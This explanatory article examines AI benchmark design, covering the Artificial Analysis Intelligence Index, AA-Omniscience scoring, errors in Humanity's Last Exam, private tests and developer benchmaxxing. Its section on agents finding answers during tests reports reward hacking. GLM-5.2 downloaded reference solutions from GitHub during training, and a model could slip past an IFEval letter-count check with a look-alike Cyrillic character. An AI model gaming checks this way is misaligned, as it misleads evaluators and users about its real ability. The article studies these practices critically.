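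Under the net score, a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, so guessing raises the expected score if the model is more than 50% sure. Under the index formula, that threshold depends on how the model did on the other questions.

Claude Opus 5.5's result is close to 1,950 correct answers, 525 wrong and 525 declined. A model with those counts would gain about 0.001 index points by answering one declined question correctly and lose about 0.005 by answering it wrongly. The gain is small because a correct answer also shrinks the denominator of the hallucination rate, which raises that rate. Answering therefore improves the model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 83%. For a model with 600 correct answers, 1,200 wrong and 1,200 declined, the threshold is about 48%. The index thus discourages guessing most strongly in models that already answer many questions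 correctly.

### From the first version to v1.1

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models in November 2025, and only three had a net score above zero. A model that declined every question would have scored zero and ranked fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8, although it was less accurate (36%) than GPT-5 and Grok 4 (both 39%). GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81%, and Grok 4 had a rate of 64%. The rate for Claude 4.1 Opus works out to about 49%, which was among the lowest at the time.

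Larger open-weight models tended to know more, but they were not consistently better at declining to answer when they did not know. A high score on the Intelligence Index did not guarantee reliable factual answers. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b scored well on the index at the time but poorly on AA-Omniscience, whereas the older Llama 3.1 405B did the opposite. The index did not yet include AA-Omniscience, so the two scores were calculated separately.

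The leading model also varied by subject. Claude 4.1 Opus came first in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had raised the top net score on the first version to 44. Much of the improvement since November 2025 came from greater knowledge, as the highest accuracy rose from 39% to 67%. Claude Fable 5.1 reached that 67%, but it gave wrong answers to a larger share of the questions it didn't get right than Claude 4.1 Opus had. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that Claude Opus 5 answered more often when uncertain, which raised its hallucination rate to 50%. Hallucination rates have fallen in Google's Gemini 4 models.

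Version 1.1 has half as many questions as the original 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed the saturated questions and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. The corrections matter because a model that answers correctly when the reference answer is wrong loses accuracy and also appears to hallucinate.

Models' net scores were 2 points lower on average than before, but the median difference was only 0.6, so a few models must have fallen much further than the rest. Artificial Analysis also published a new sample of questions, chosen so that models perform about the same on it as on the private questions.

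The company runs the test only once per model. For the first version, Jackson and colleagues ran it ten times on a sample of models and found a standard deviation below 0.005, which is less than half a point if they measured it before multiplying the score by 100. Random variation between runs is therefore far too small to explain the 6-point gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5.

Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached the highest accuracy on v1.1, 79%, according to Artificial Analysis. Even if it had answered every other question incorrectly, its net score would be about 58, higher than Gemini 4 Carbon's 54. The lowest hallucination rate is 4%, which Gemini 4 Carbon reaches at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

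Anthropic's safety system can pass flagged questions from the Claude Fable models to another model, which was Claude Opus 4.8 for Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis recorded this in about 8% of index tasks in June, mostly on scientific questions in tests such as AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Fable 5's score therefore includes answers from Claude Opus 4.8. Customers get the same substitution, so the score still describes the service they buy, but it may understate what Claude Fable 5 itself knows.

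### Humanity's Last Exam and its errors

HLE-Diamond is a revised selection from Humanity's Last Exam, a test created by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. They wanted a harder test because models already scored above 90% on popular ones such as MMLU, according to their 2026 paper in *Nature*, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

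According to Scale AI, nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed questions. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. The public set has 2,500 questions. About 14% require the model to understand a picture, and 24% are multiple choice.

Checking such questions is difficult because few people know enough to spot a mistake. The makers offered rewards for reports of significant errors until Scale AI closed the programme on 21 March 2025. *HLE-Verified* (2026) later reviewed the exam and confirmed only 668 questions as correct. Another 689 remained uncertain, and the review lists the expertise needed to settle them. The other 1,143, or 46% of the exam, were left for revision. Their faults included ambiguous wording, wrong answers, and explanations that did not match the answers.

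On average, eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised exam. At the 10% weight that Humanity's Last Exam had in version 4.3, that gain would add 0.7 to 1 point to the index. The uncertain questions are not necessarily wrong, so the review doesn't establish how many faults the exam had. The review does show that the original scores understated what models could do, as the audit of CritPt showed for physics.

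### HLE-Diamond

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI cleaned and refined the original questions with help from research communities and kept 1,000. Half of them test reasoning and half test knowledge. About 27% of the questions (272) include images, almost twice the original share. Artificial Analysis previously used only the 2,158 text questions from Humanity's Last Exam, so image questions are new to this part of the index.

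For each question, the model gives an explanation, an answer and a confidence score. Only the answer affects the index. A model that admits it doesn't know gets the same zero as one that is confidently wrong, so guessing can only help. AA-Omniscience has the opposite incentive, so a model that does well on both has to follow each test's instructions instead of always guessing or always being cautious.

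The leading models at the release of version 5 found the knowledge questions harder:

| Model (max effort) | Reasoning | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – | 60% |

Claude Opus 5.5's whole lead over GPT-6 Astra came from the knowledge half, where it answered about 40 more questions correctly. That added 0.4 points to its index score. One likely reason for the difference between the halves is that a model can work out a difficult deduction by reasoning for longer, but it can't derive an obscure fact it never learned. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on HLE-Diamond a day after the release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model according to Artificial Analysis, scored 37%.

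### Testing memory when models can search

The knowledge half of HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience together make up 20% of the index. Giving memory this much weight is open to question, because many people use models that can search the web. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs background knowledge to search well, for example to recognise an acronym or understand the context of a request. A model that misjudges its own knowledge may also search when it doesn't need to, or fail to search when it does.

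These are good reasons to test memory, but they don't show that a model with a high hallucination rate here will also make things up when it has search results. Testing that would require running the same questions with search on. None of the nine tests in version 5 measures how well a model finds facts on the web.

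## How developers raise scores without making better models

A test score is useful only if a model that scores higher is also better at similar work outside the test. Benchmaxxing, industry slang for tuning a model so that its scores on known tests rise more than its general ability, weakens that link. *When Will The Benchmaxxing Plague End?* (Heiner, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which a developer announces a model with impressive charts, users find it disappointing, and they accuse the developer of benchmaxxing. Heiner speaks for Surge AI, which made GDP.pdf and has a commercial interest in criticising other companies' tests.

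The accusation covers very different practices, some of which involve no dishonesty. RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture on training methods, explains that benchmark results guide every training decision, from the mix of data to the choice of which saved version to release. A team that works this way will gradually fit its models to the tests, even if nobody intends to. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* also notes that researchers may tune models to particular tests "consciously or subconsciously".

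### Test questions in the training data

The most direct way to raise a score is contamination, which means training the model on the test questions. Heiner argues that a developer has to work to keep published questions out of its training data, so contamination can happen by accident. A developer could also add the questions on purpose, and the resulting scores would look the same.

One way to detect contamination is to show a model the start of a test question and see whether it can continue word for word. Heiner reports that Claude Opus could do this with SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test based on real bug reports, and could also reproduce answers. Any model trained on public code will remember some of it, so Surge AI also checked how well the model remembered other material from the same projects. He adds that Anthropic published a SWE-bench score for Claude Opus 4.8 without disclosing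 the contamination, though these are all one company's claims about another's model.

A model that remembers every question on a test might have solved them anyway, so its recall doesn't show how much its score is inflated. To measure the inflation, a tester can write new questions of the same kind, or change the names and numbers in the old ones, and test several models on both sets. Suppose model A falls from 90% on the old questions to 78% on the new ones, and model B from 88% to 86%. Harder questions alone should have lowered both scores by a similar amount, so model A's extra loss of 10 percentage points suggests that it remembered some of the old answers.

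Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience was an imperfect experiment of this kind. When Artificial Analysis replaced the published questions, a few models' scores fell much further than the rest, as they would if those models had trained on the published questions. But the company revised other questions at the same time, which could also have hurt some models more than others.

The new public sample will be better for detecting whether a model was trained on the public questions, because models scored about the same on it as on the private questions at release. If a future model scores much higher on the public ones, it was probably trained on them.

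### Training on imitations of a test

A developer can also write thousands of new questions that match a test's subjects, format and style, and train the model on them. The training data contains no questions from the test itself, so a search for copies finds nothing. Developers usually do this deliberately, though many would call it training the model on a useful skill.

Hill-Smith told Latent Space that he considered this the biggest problem in benchmarking, though he wouldn't call it "shenanigans" and didn't mean training on the test itself. He gave the example of competition mathematics, at which models had become exceptional. He said the same reasoning has some value for a coding agent, but the gains clearly do not carry over one for one.

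The clearest measurement of the effect comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a model on the same amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, whose results closely track the Arena's ranking. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mix.

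The amount of training stayed the same, so the improvement came from the kind of data. Some of the improvement may be real, since Arena prompts come from people using a chatbot. But Singh and colleagues found limited benefits on other tasks, so anyone who took the higher win rate as a sign of general ability would have overestimated the model.

Developers also had uneven access to this data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A developer receives the prompts that visitors send to its models, so entering more models brings in more data. When Singh's team entered three models instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

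Models can also learn what voters like. Heiner shows an answer to "What time is it?" that uses bold text, emoji, bullet points and several options. Voters comparing answers side by side may reward that style, but few people who want to know the time would prefer it.

A model can score higher on an automatically checked test by learning what the checker accepts. Heiner describes an AutomationBench task in which the checker accepts a phone number in only one format, although the instructions don't specify one. Claude Haiku and Claude Fable both scored 20% on it. Haiku made real mistakes, while Fable did the work correctly 80% of the time but often used a different phone format. A developer who trained Fable on similar tasks could teach it the accepted format and raise its score on this task from 20% to 80% without making it any more useful.

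An outsider can look for this kind of training by comparing a model's results on different tests of the same skill. A model that does very well on the best-known test but poorly on the others is suspect. However, it may have an unusual mix of strengths, so uneven results are weaker evidence than a drop in score on fresh versions of the same questions.

### Releasing the best of many versions

Before a launch, a developer often has several versions of a model that are about equally good. If it tests all of them on a public leaderboard and publishes only the best score, that score will be too high even if every measurement was fair.

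Singh and colleagues studied 2 million Arena comparisons involving 243 models from 42 developers. They counted 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, all in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. Another 16 Meta versions appeared on the Arena's separate leaderboard for image understanding. They found none from academic laboratories. Developers in the private programme could withdraw any score they didn't like.

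The advantage arises because a measured rating is a mixture of skill and luck. Suppose N versions have the same true rating β and the random error in each measurement has a standard deviation of σ. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the expected rating of the best one is:

Expected best rating = β + c × σ

The factor c depends only on N. It is 0 for one version, 0.56 for two, 1.54 for ten and about 2.0 for 27.

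To test this on the real leaderboard, the team entered two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B without telling the organisers. One was rated 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each rating had a margin of error of roughly 21 points. If that is a 95% margin, σ is about 11 points, and the highest-rated of 27 identical copies would on average be rated about 22 points too high.

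Singh and colleagues also simulated the effect, but their figures conflict. In one place they report a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and in another about 50 points from testing 20. The experiment with identical copies is therefore firmer evidence, although it covers only one pair.

In a second experiment, two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. That difference is large enough that some of it is probably real, so choosing the better version is a sensible product decision, at least for a chatbot. It is unfair to hide the other scores and to give only some developers the chance to choose.

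Some developers deliberately submit many versions and withdraw most of the scores, which outsiders can hardly detect because the withdrawn scores are unpublished. Singh and colleagues had to collect random comparisons from the site and count the unfamiliar model names. They also point to rapid changes at the top. An experimental Gemini model took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and another Gemini model won it back the next day. They recommend publishing every score and limiting each developer to about three private versions at a time.

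Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that visitors rarely saw one of their own models. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to treat the findings with caution, but it doesn't explain why two identical copies of a model received different ratings.

The same arithmetic applies to the Intelligence Index on a smaller scale. Hill-Smith said in January that the company repeats its tests until the 95% margin on the index is at most one point either way. With a one-point margin, a developer who had ten equally good versions tested and released the one with the best score would gain about 0.8 points on average. Developers give the company private access to models for testing, so they may be able to do this, but the documented cases all come from Chatbot Arena.

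### Submitting a model that customers don't get

A developer can also send the testers a special version of its model. In the best-known case, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and advertised a high Chatbot Arena rating earned by an "experimental chat version". Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it differed from the model people could download. The Arena's organisers said Meta should have made the difference clearer. The downloadable version later ranked far lower.

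Some users went further and accused Meta of training on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at the company, denied this and attributed the uneven quality people saw to technical problems in newly launched services. The denial may well be true, but it doesn't explain the Arena result, since a special chat version can win votes without being trained on test questions.

Sending a special version is always deliberate, though a developer may disclose it in a footnote, as Meta did. Once the model is on sale, a tester can easily detect the difference by running the same test on the public version. Artificial Analysis does this under what Hill-Smith called its "mystery shopper" policy. It registers accounts that don't use its own internet domain, so that the developer can't recognise it, and repeats its tests on the public service. He said developers know about the policy and have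 never objected, because each wants to be sure its competitors can't cheat. The check has to wait for the public version, so a launch-day score may stand for a while before anyone can verify it.

### Favourable settings and selective charts

Developers have the most freedom in their own launch charts, where they decide which tests to show and how to run them. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examined 139 model releases from 11 developers in 2025. The announcements highlighted 231 benchmarks, of which 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer and 38.5% in only one release. The paper concludes that developers use these benchmarks more to position their products than to measure them.

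Even when two developers show the same test, their figures may not be comparable. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared the charts that accompanied four major releases in early September 2026. The table shows three results that differ between Anthropic's and Meta's charts. OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer.

| Test and model | Anthropic's chart | Meta's chart |
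|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 5 | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench, Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| AutomationBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Marie suspects the discrepancies come from differences in the test version, harness, tools, limits or scoring. Scoring is a likely cause for AutomationBench, because the gaps are about as large as the one between GPT-6 Astra's scores with and without partial credit. Both charts could therefore be accurate. Meta's figures also made its competitors look better, so a discrepancy isn't necessarily a sign of manipulation.

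Marie's main complaint is that developers treat their own models and their competitors' differently. They test a new model with the latest harness and the highest effort setting, but for competitors they use older results from leaderboards or rival announcements. Google, for example, took a competitor's OSWorld score from Anthropic's launch page. Quoting a published score is reasonable if the test conditions match, but on agentic tests they often don't. Marie cites the SWE-agent paper, in which a coding harness improved GPT-4 Turbo's results by 10.7 percentage points without any change to the model.

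It is hard to tell whether such a chart is deliberate or just the result of a hurried launch. Readers can catch many problems by checking the notes on methods, and a tester can settle how the models compare by running them all under the same conditions. Artificial Analysis was founded to do that, so this route affects its index much less than the other routes do. A developer can still influence the result a little through the settings it recommends for its model.

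### Agents that find the answer during the test

In agentic tests, a model may pass by copying a solution it finds or tricking the checker instead of doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. The model usually learns this in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful attempts. If the training program can't tell an honest solution from a copied one, it rewards both.

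*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article about the open-weight model GLM-5.2, describes how this happened on coding tasks. The training program marked each attempt as a pass or a fail, and an agent could pass by downloading a reference solution from GitHub. GLM-5.2 took shortcuts like this more often than its predecessor, GLM-5.1. This could happen without the developer, Z.ai, intending it, but a developer becomes responsible if it notices the behavior and publishes the scores anyway.

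Weak checks encourage the same behaviour. Heiner gives an example from IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions. One task is to write a story in which the capital letter I appears no more than once. The checker only counts that letter and doesn't check whether the answer is a story. A model can get around the limit by replacing the letter with a Cyrillic character that looks identical.

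These tricks show up in the harness's record of everything an agent does. A tester can search that record for downloaded solutions, as FrontierCode does, or cut off internet access. Tricks that use only permitted actions are harder to spot, and someone usually has to read the answers to find them.

GLM-5.2 also shows that a habit of reward hacking reveals little about a model's overall quality. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, a commentary from the week after its release, treated its benchmark results as a ceiling on its ability and expected it to be worse at nearly everything the tests did not cover. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then ran its own evaluations and concluded in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI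 had released six months earlier. GLM-5.2's published scores may still have been too high, since CAISI compared it with other models on tests of its own choosing and did not try to reproduce Z.ai's results.

### When training towards a test is real progress

Training a model towards a good test can teach it useful things, much as students learn useful things by preparing for exams. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress despite their faults.

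The classic example is ImageNet, a test of classifying pictures. In 2012, an eight-layer neural network beat the other programs by a wide margin, and its success started the boom in deep learning. Researchers had been trying to win the test, but the winning methods worked on far more than ImageNet's pictures.

Artificial Analysis also wants some of its tests to influence what developers work on. Hill-Smith said that almost every earlier benchmark had created an incentive to guess, and that AA-Omniscience was meant to change this. If a developer trains a model to admit ignorance because the index rewards it, users benefit too. He also encouraged people who use the company's image and video comparisons to propose test categories for things they need that models do badly, since developers may then start working on them.

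The defence holds only as long as the improvement carries over to other work. Heiner describes how that can change during training. At first, the benchmark score and people's ratings of the model rise together. Later, the score keeps rising while the ratings level off and then, with more tuning, fall, so training that began as real progress can end as benchmaxxing. A developer that looks only at the benchmark won't notice the turning point. To find it, the developer has to keep asking people to judge the model's work, which is slow and expensive, and then be willing to stop while the score is still rising.

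### What Artificial Analysis says it wants to prevent

In September, Artificial Analysis wrote that version 4.2 had more "private test sets to prevent gaming" and that holding data back "reduces the ability for labs to game evaluations". The October announcement of version 5 gives a narrower reason, and only for FrontierCode 2.0, whose tasks stay private "to avoid contamination". Artificial Analysis doesn't use the word "benchmaxxing" in its announcements of versions 4.2 and 5, and its founders didn't use it in the Latent Space interview.

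Gaming could include every route described here, whereas contamination covers only the first. Withholding questions makes it harder to train on them but has no obvious effect on a developer that submits a special version or picks the best of ten.

In January, Hill-Smith saw "no silver bullet" apart from continually replacing the tests with new ones that measure what users care about. Heiner estimates that 1,000 good coding tasks, at 60 hours each and $250 an hour, would cost $15 million. Replacing a third of them every year would add $5 million a year. A company that can keep its questions secret can use them for longer before paying for new ones.

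## What is private in version 5, and what privacy can prevent

Five of the nine tests in version 5 are private: AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode 2.0 and AA-Omniscience (15% each), CritPt (10%) and AutomationBench-AA (5%). Together they make up 60% of the index, the first time private tests have outweighed public ones. GDP.pdf, HLE-Diamond and the two Terminal-Bench tests are public.

### What the 60% counts

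The private tests carry 60% of the weight but contain 76% of the tasks (3,920 of 5,156). The difference comes from AA-Omniscience, whose 3,000 short questions carry only 15% of the weight. Without it, the private tests would have 43% of the tasks and 53% of the weight.

Artificial Analysis counts tests with "private test sets or held-out answers" as private, so a test can qualify even if anyone can read its questions. CritPt may be one such test, since in September the company listed only CritPt's solutions as held-out data. Version 5 also keeps secret which 40 of CritPt's 70 problems count towards the score. If the 60% figure covered only tests with secret questions, it might exclude CritPt and fall to 50%.

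The private share tripled between June and October:

| Version | Private share | Private tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 (June) | 20% | AA-Omniscience, CritPt |
| 4.2 (4 September) | 40% | The same, plus AA-Briefcase |
| 4.3 (7 September) | 45% | The same, plus AutomationBench-AA |
| 5.0 (27 October) | 60% | The same, plus FrontierCode 2.0 |

The figure for version 4.1 comes from the September announcement, in which Artificial Analysis said 40% was double the earlier share. If AA-Briefcase entered the index at its present weight, it accounts for 15 of the 20 added percentage points. The other 5 would come from heavier weights on the two older tests, which fits the company's statement that it had given held-out tests more weight. The later increases match the weights of the two tests the company added.

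### Who holds the private tests

| Test | Maker | What is secret | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | Artificial Analysis | Four projects with their files and criteria | A fifth project |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Artificial Analysis | Questions and answers | A sample of questions |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Cognition | Tasks, hidden tests and criteria | The original software projects and a few described tasks |
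| CritPt v2 | Physicists at several institutions | Solutions and the list of 40 problems | An example problem from the first version |
| AutomationBench-AA | Zapier | 657 tasks | A sample task and a code repository |

Artificial Analysis made the tests that carry half of the private weight. Cognition and Zapier made another third, and academics the remaining sixth.

Others besides the makers have access to the private tests. Artificial Analysis keeps internal copies of all its test data, so at least two companies hold FrontierCode and AutomationBench. It also runs most agentic tasks on computers rented from E2B, which therefore handles the project files. CritPt's developers grade the answers on their own server, so Artificial Analysis doesn't need the solutions.

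### What secrecy blocks, slows and leaves open

Secrecy works best against accidental contamination, because a developer that collects text from the web can't pick up questions that were never posted there. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, gives an example of such contamination. GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones, probably because it had memorised the old ones.

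Secrecy does less against the other ways to raise a score:

| Route to a higher score | Effect of secrecy | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the questions by accident | Mostly blocks it | The questions aren't on the web, though they can leak |
| Training on the questions on purpose | Slows it | A developer would have to recover them from its own records |
| Training on imitations | Slows it | Samples and published instructions still show the format |
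| Publishing the best of many versions | Leaves it open | The developer needs only the scores |
| Submitting a special version | Leaves it open | Retesting the public service is what catches this |
| Choosing favourable settings | Blocks some of it | A developer without the test can't run it in its own way |
| Finding the answer during the test | Slows it | The task is secret, but a solution to the same problem may be online |

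Imitation is hard to stop even when a test is private. Artificial Analysis publishes the subjects of its tests, the answer formats and many of the exact instructions. Its new AA-Omniscience sample can help detect contamination, but it is also a good template for practice questions.

A developer may not even need a template. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper about a family of English-French models, describes a version that its makers deliberately trained on public test sets. They then tested it on other benchmarks, which they had left out of the training data. Its scores rose on some of these, by as much as 17 points on CareQA, and fell on none. Training aimed at public tests can therefore raise scores on tests a model has never seen. Some of that gain may be real learning, and a private test can't separate that part from the rest.

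### Developers still receive the questions

A proprietary model runs on its developer's servers or a partner's, so a tester has to send the questions there. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer's service receives these prompts in plain text. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) makes the same point.

The exposure is large, since a full run of the five private tests involves 4,494 attempts, including repeats and the 30 CritPt problems that don't count towards the index. The service receives the same questions again for each new model and each effort setting. In agentic tests it also receives the contents of every file the model opens.

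Grading with AI judges also exposes the marking material. The judges receive the reference answers for AA-Omniscience, the criteria for AA-Briefcase and some of the criteria for FrontierCode. These three tests make up 45% of the index. An OpenAI model grades AA-Omniscience, so if OpenAI hosts that model, its servers process the reference answers whenever any company's model takes the test.

A leak would help a developer more on some tests than on others. The answers to AA-Omniscience are facts, so a developer who had only the questions could look them up. A developer with a leaked CritPt problem would still have to solve it. A FrontierCode prompt doesn't show which mistakes would make a maintainer reject the change.

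A developer can also receive a prompt without training on it. Isaac, Messing and Lum write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that contracts and zero-logging protocols, under which the developer doesn't store the prompts, have long protected outside tests. The announcements of versions 4.2 and 5 don't mention any such terms. Trask and colleagues argue that contracts depend on trust and can't rule out an accidental leak. They cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models, but this finding doesn't show that the data leaked through a developer's service.

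The anonymous accounts that Artificial Analysis uses to retest public models don't solve this problem. A developer could search its records for the published AA-Briefcase instructions and find the test without knowing who owned the account. Anonymity also makes an agreement not to store the test difficult, since the developer would need to know which account the agreement covered.

If a model is open-weight, a tester can avoid all this by downloading it and running it on their own computers. That was impossible for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet available when version 5 came out.

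### Testing a model without showing it the questions

Trask and colleagues, most of whom work for Google or the software organisation OpenMined, propose putting the model and the test together in a secure enclave. This is a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory with a key that even the computer's owner can't read.

Before sending anything, both sides ask the enclave for a signed fingerprint of the software it is running and compare it with the fingerprint of the published code. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the tester sends the questions. The enclave runs the test, returns the overall results and shuts down. Either side can hide parts of its own code, but the hidden parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

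In a 2024 trial, the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic tested GPT-2, an old model, on five rows of data. The 2026 pilot used a proprietary model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and private prompts from the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute also tested the model with its own prompts about harmful content. Trask and colleagues put the extra computation at less than 5%.

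The method would close the most obvious gap in the index's privacy, but the cloud provider and the chip maker could still break the protection by working together. Anyone who found a flaw in the software could also break it. In the pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud service, so the testers had to trust the chip makers not to help Google.

Applying it to the index would also be much harder than sending a list of prompts to a small model. An AA-Briefcase task can take 500 turns in a sandbox, and its judges come from three companies. Those judges would have to run in the enclave too, or the submissions would have to leave it. If the tester received only overall results, it would struggle to find faulty questions.

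An enclave could even make it easier to submit a special version of a model. The tester can't inspect the weights, so it would need another way to confirm that the submitted model is the one customers use. For example, it could send the same harmless prompts to the enclave and the public service and compare the answers.

### Whether private tests last longer

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found no meaningful difference in saturation between private and public ones. It concludes that test makers shouldn't rely on secrecy alone to keep a benchmark useful.

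Their measure compares the gap between the best model and the fifth-best with the statistical uncertainty in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Saturation = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of the difference. A result near 1 means the top models' scores are too close to distinguish. On the mathematics test MATH-500, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives a saturation of 0.92. On Humanity's Last Exam, the top five scores spanned 11.4 percentage points, which gives 0.22. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher.

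Only four of the 60 tests were private, which is too few to show that privacy makes no difference. Suppose that half of all public tests were saturated but only a quarter of private ones. A sample of four private tests would still have a 26% chance of including at least two saturated ones, so the study could easily miss an effect of that size.

The study also measures saturation, whereas privacy is meant to stop models from memorising answers. A test can saturate simply because the leading models have all become good at the task. Scores have risen much faster on AutomationBench-AA, which is private, than on GDP.pdf, which is public. Privacy didn't prevent that rise, but it makes memorised answers a less likely explanation.

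Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually adapt to any fixed test format, even when no questions leak. That fits what is known about training on imitations, but they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. They recommend regular updates, among other remedies, and in January Hill-Smith told Latent Space that the company would update AA-Omniscience over time. But updates don't always prevent saturation. LiveBench, whose makers regularly replace questions to limit contamination, had a saturation of 0.99 with top scores of only about 79%.

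A benchmark's age and size were the two factors most consistently linked to saturation. Larger tests were less saturated, but this is partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. If the best model scores 60% and the fifth-best 50%, the formula gives 0.88 for a test with 40 questions and 0.33 for one with 3,000.

Two models' scores must be further apart on a small test than on a large one before the test can separate them, and three of the index's private tests (CritPt, AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode) have fewer than 150 tasks each. Repeated attempts reduce some of the noise on CritPt and FrontierCode, but they don't add new problems. The study's formula doesn't apply directly to Elo ratings, so it can't be used to measure how close AA-Briefcase is to saturation.

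### Trusting a test that outsiders can't inspect

Keeping a test private also hides its mistakes. Reviewers could flag 46% of Humanity's Last Exam for revision because they could read the questions and answers. If AA-Omniscience or AA-Briefcase had similar faults, outsiders would have little chance of finding them.

Truong and colleagues propose a compromise: keep a benchmark's content private and make its design public. Content includes the questions, the answers and the rules for scoring them. Design means what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. They compare five existing cases:

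| Test | Secrecy of content | Openness of design |
|---|---|---|
| SAT, a US university admissions test | Live questions are secret | Specifications and validity studies are public |
| Face Recognition Vendor Test, run by a US government institute | Medium to high | Moderate |
| SEAL, Scale AI's private leaderboards | High | Low to moderate |
| Chatbot Arena | Medium to high | Moderate |
| HELM, Stanford University's benchmark suite | Low | High |

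The SAT comes close to their ideal, because its makers keep the questions in current use secret but publish studies of how well the scores predict university grades. Truong and colleagues add that AI tests need stricter secrecy than exams for people, because people remember few of the questions, while a model's developer can store every one.

By this standard, Artificial Analysis does well on openness about its methods. It publishes its weights, grading methods and many of its prompts, and anyone can download its Stirrup harness. It offers less evidence of validity. The announcement of version 5 doesn't show that models with higher index scores do better at real work outside the tests. Showing this would be the closest equivalent to the SAT's studies.

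The proposal is unclear about whether an index's formula for combining results should be public. Truong and colleagues count the formula as content and warn that developers can optimise for a known one, as they did for Chatbot Arena's, but elsewhere they call for open scoring methods.

They also describe economic models in which hiding the weights can help. In one, a developer that doesn't know which of two sets of weights will apply has to improve on everything. Hiding the weights can work better than publishing them if the developer is risk-averse and knows its own strengths better than the tester does. Artificial Analysis changes its weights often enough to create some of that uncertainty about future scores. Hiding the current weights would create more, but readers could no longer see how much each test contributes or work out how different weights would change the ranking.

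### Conflicts of interest

When outsiders can't inspect a test, the interests of the people who run it matter more. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) examines the risks of evaluators that hide some or all of their process. Truong and colleagues draw on that work to criticise Scale AI, which both sells training data and runs private tests. Its clients could gain an advantage if the data they buy resembles the test, even if nobody planned it. This is less of a concern for the index, because the tests it uses from Scale AI and Surge AI are public and others can run them.

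The problem is sharper for FrontierCode because Cognition holds the secret tasks and also trains models, so it could train on those tasks without outsiders noticing. The first results give no sign of this. Cognition's SWE-2 did much worse on version 2.0 than on version 1.1, and Artificial Analysis got almost the same scores as Cognition for three models from other companies. But Cognition could still train future models on the tasks. Artificial Analysis could remove this doubt by leaving FrontierCode out of the index scores for Cognition's models.

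Zapier sells automation software that includes AI agents, so it benefits from attention to this kind of work. Any reason for it to favour one leading model over another is less obvious, and its test counts for only 5% of the index.

Artificial Analysis earns money from the industry it rates. Companies that use AI buy subscriptions to its reports, which cover questions such as whether to rent computing power or pay for a ready-made service. Companies that build AI pay it to test their products privately, sometimes with benchmarks made to their specifications. Artificial Analysis (2025) also advertised "AI Launch Support", which included "trusted performance metrics, brand assets, and independent validation". Subscriptions started at $3,000 per quarter.

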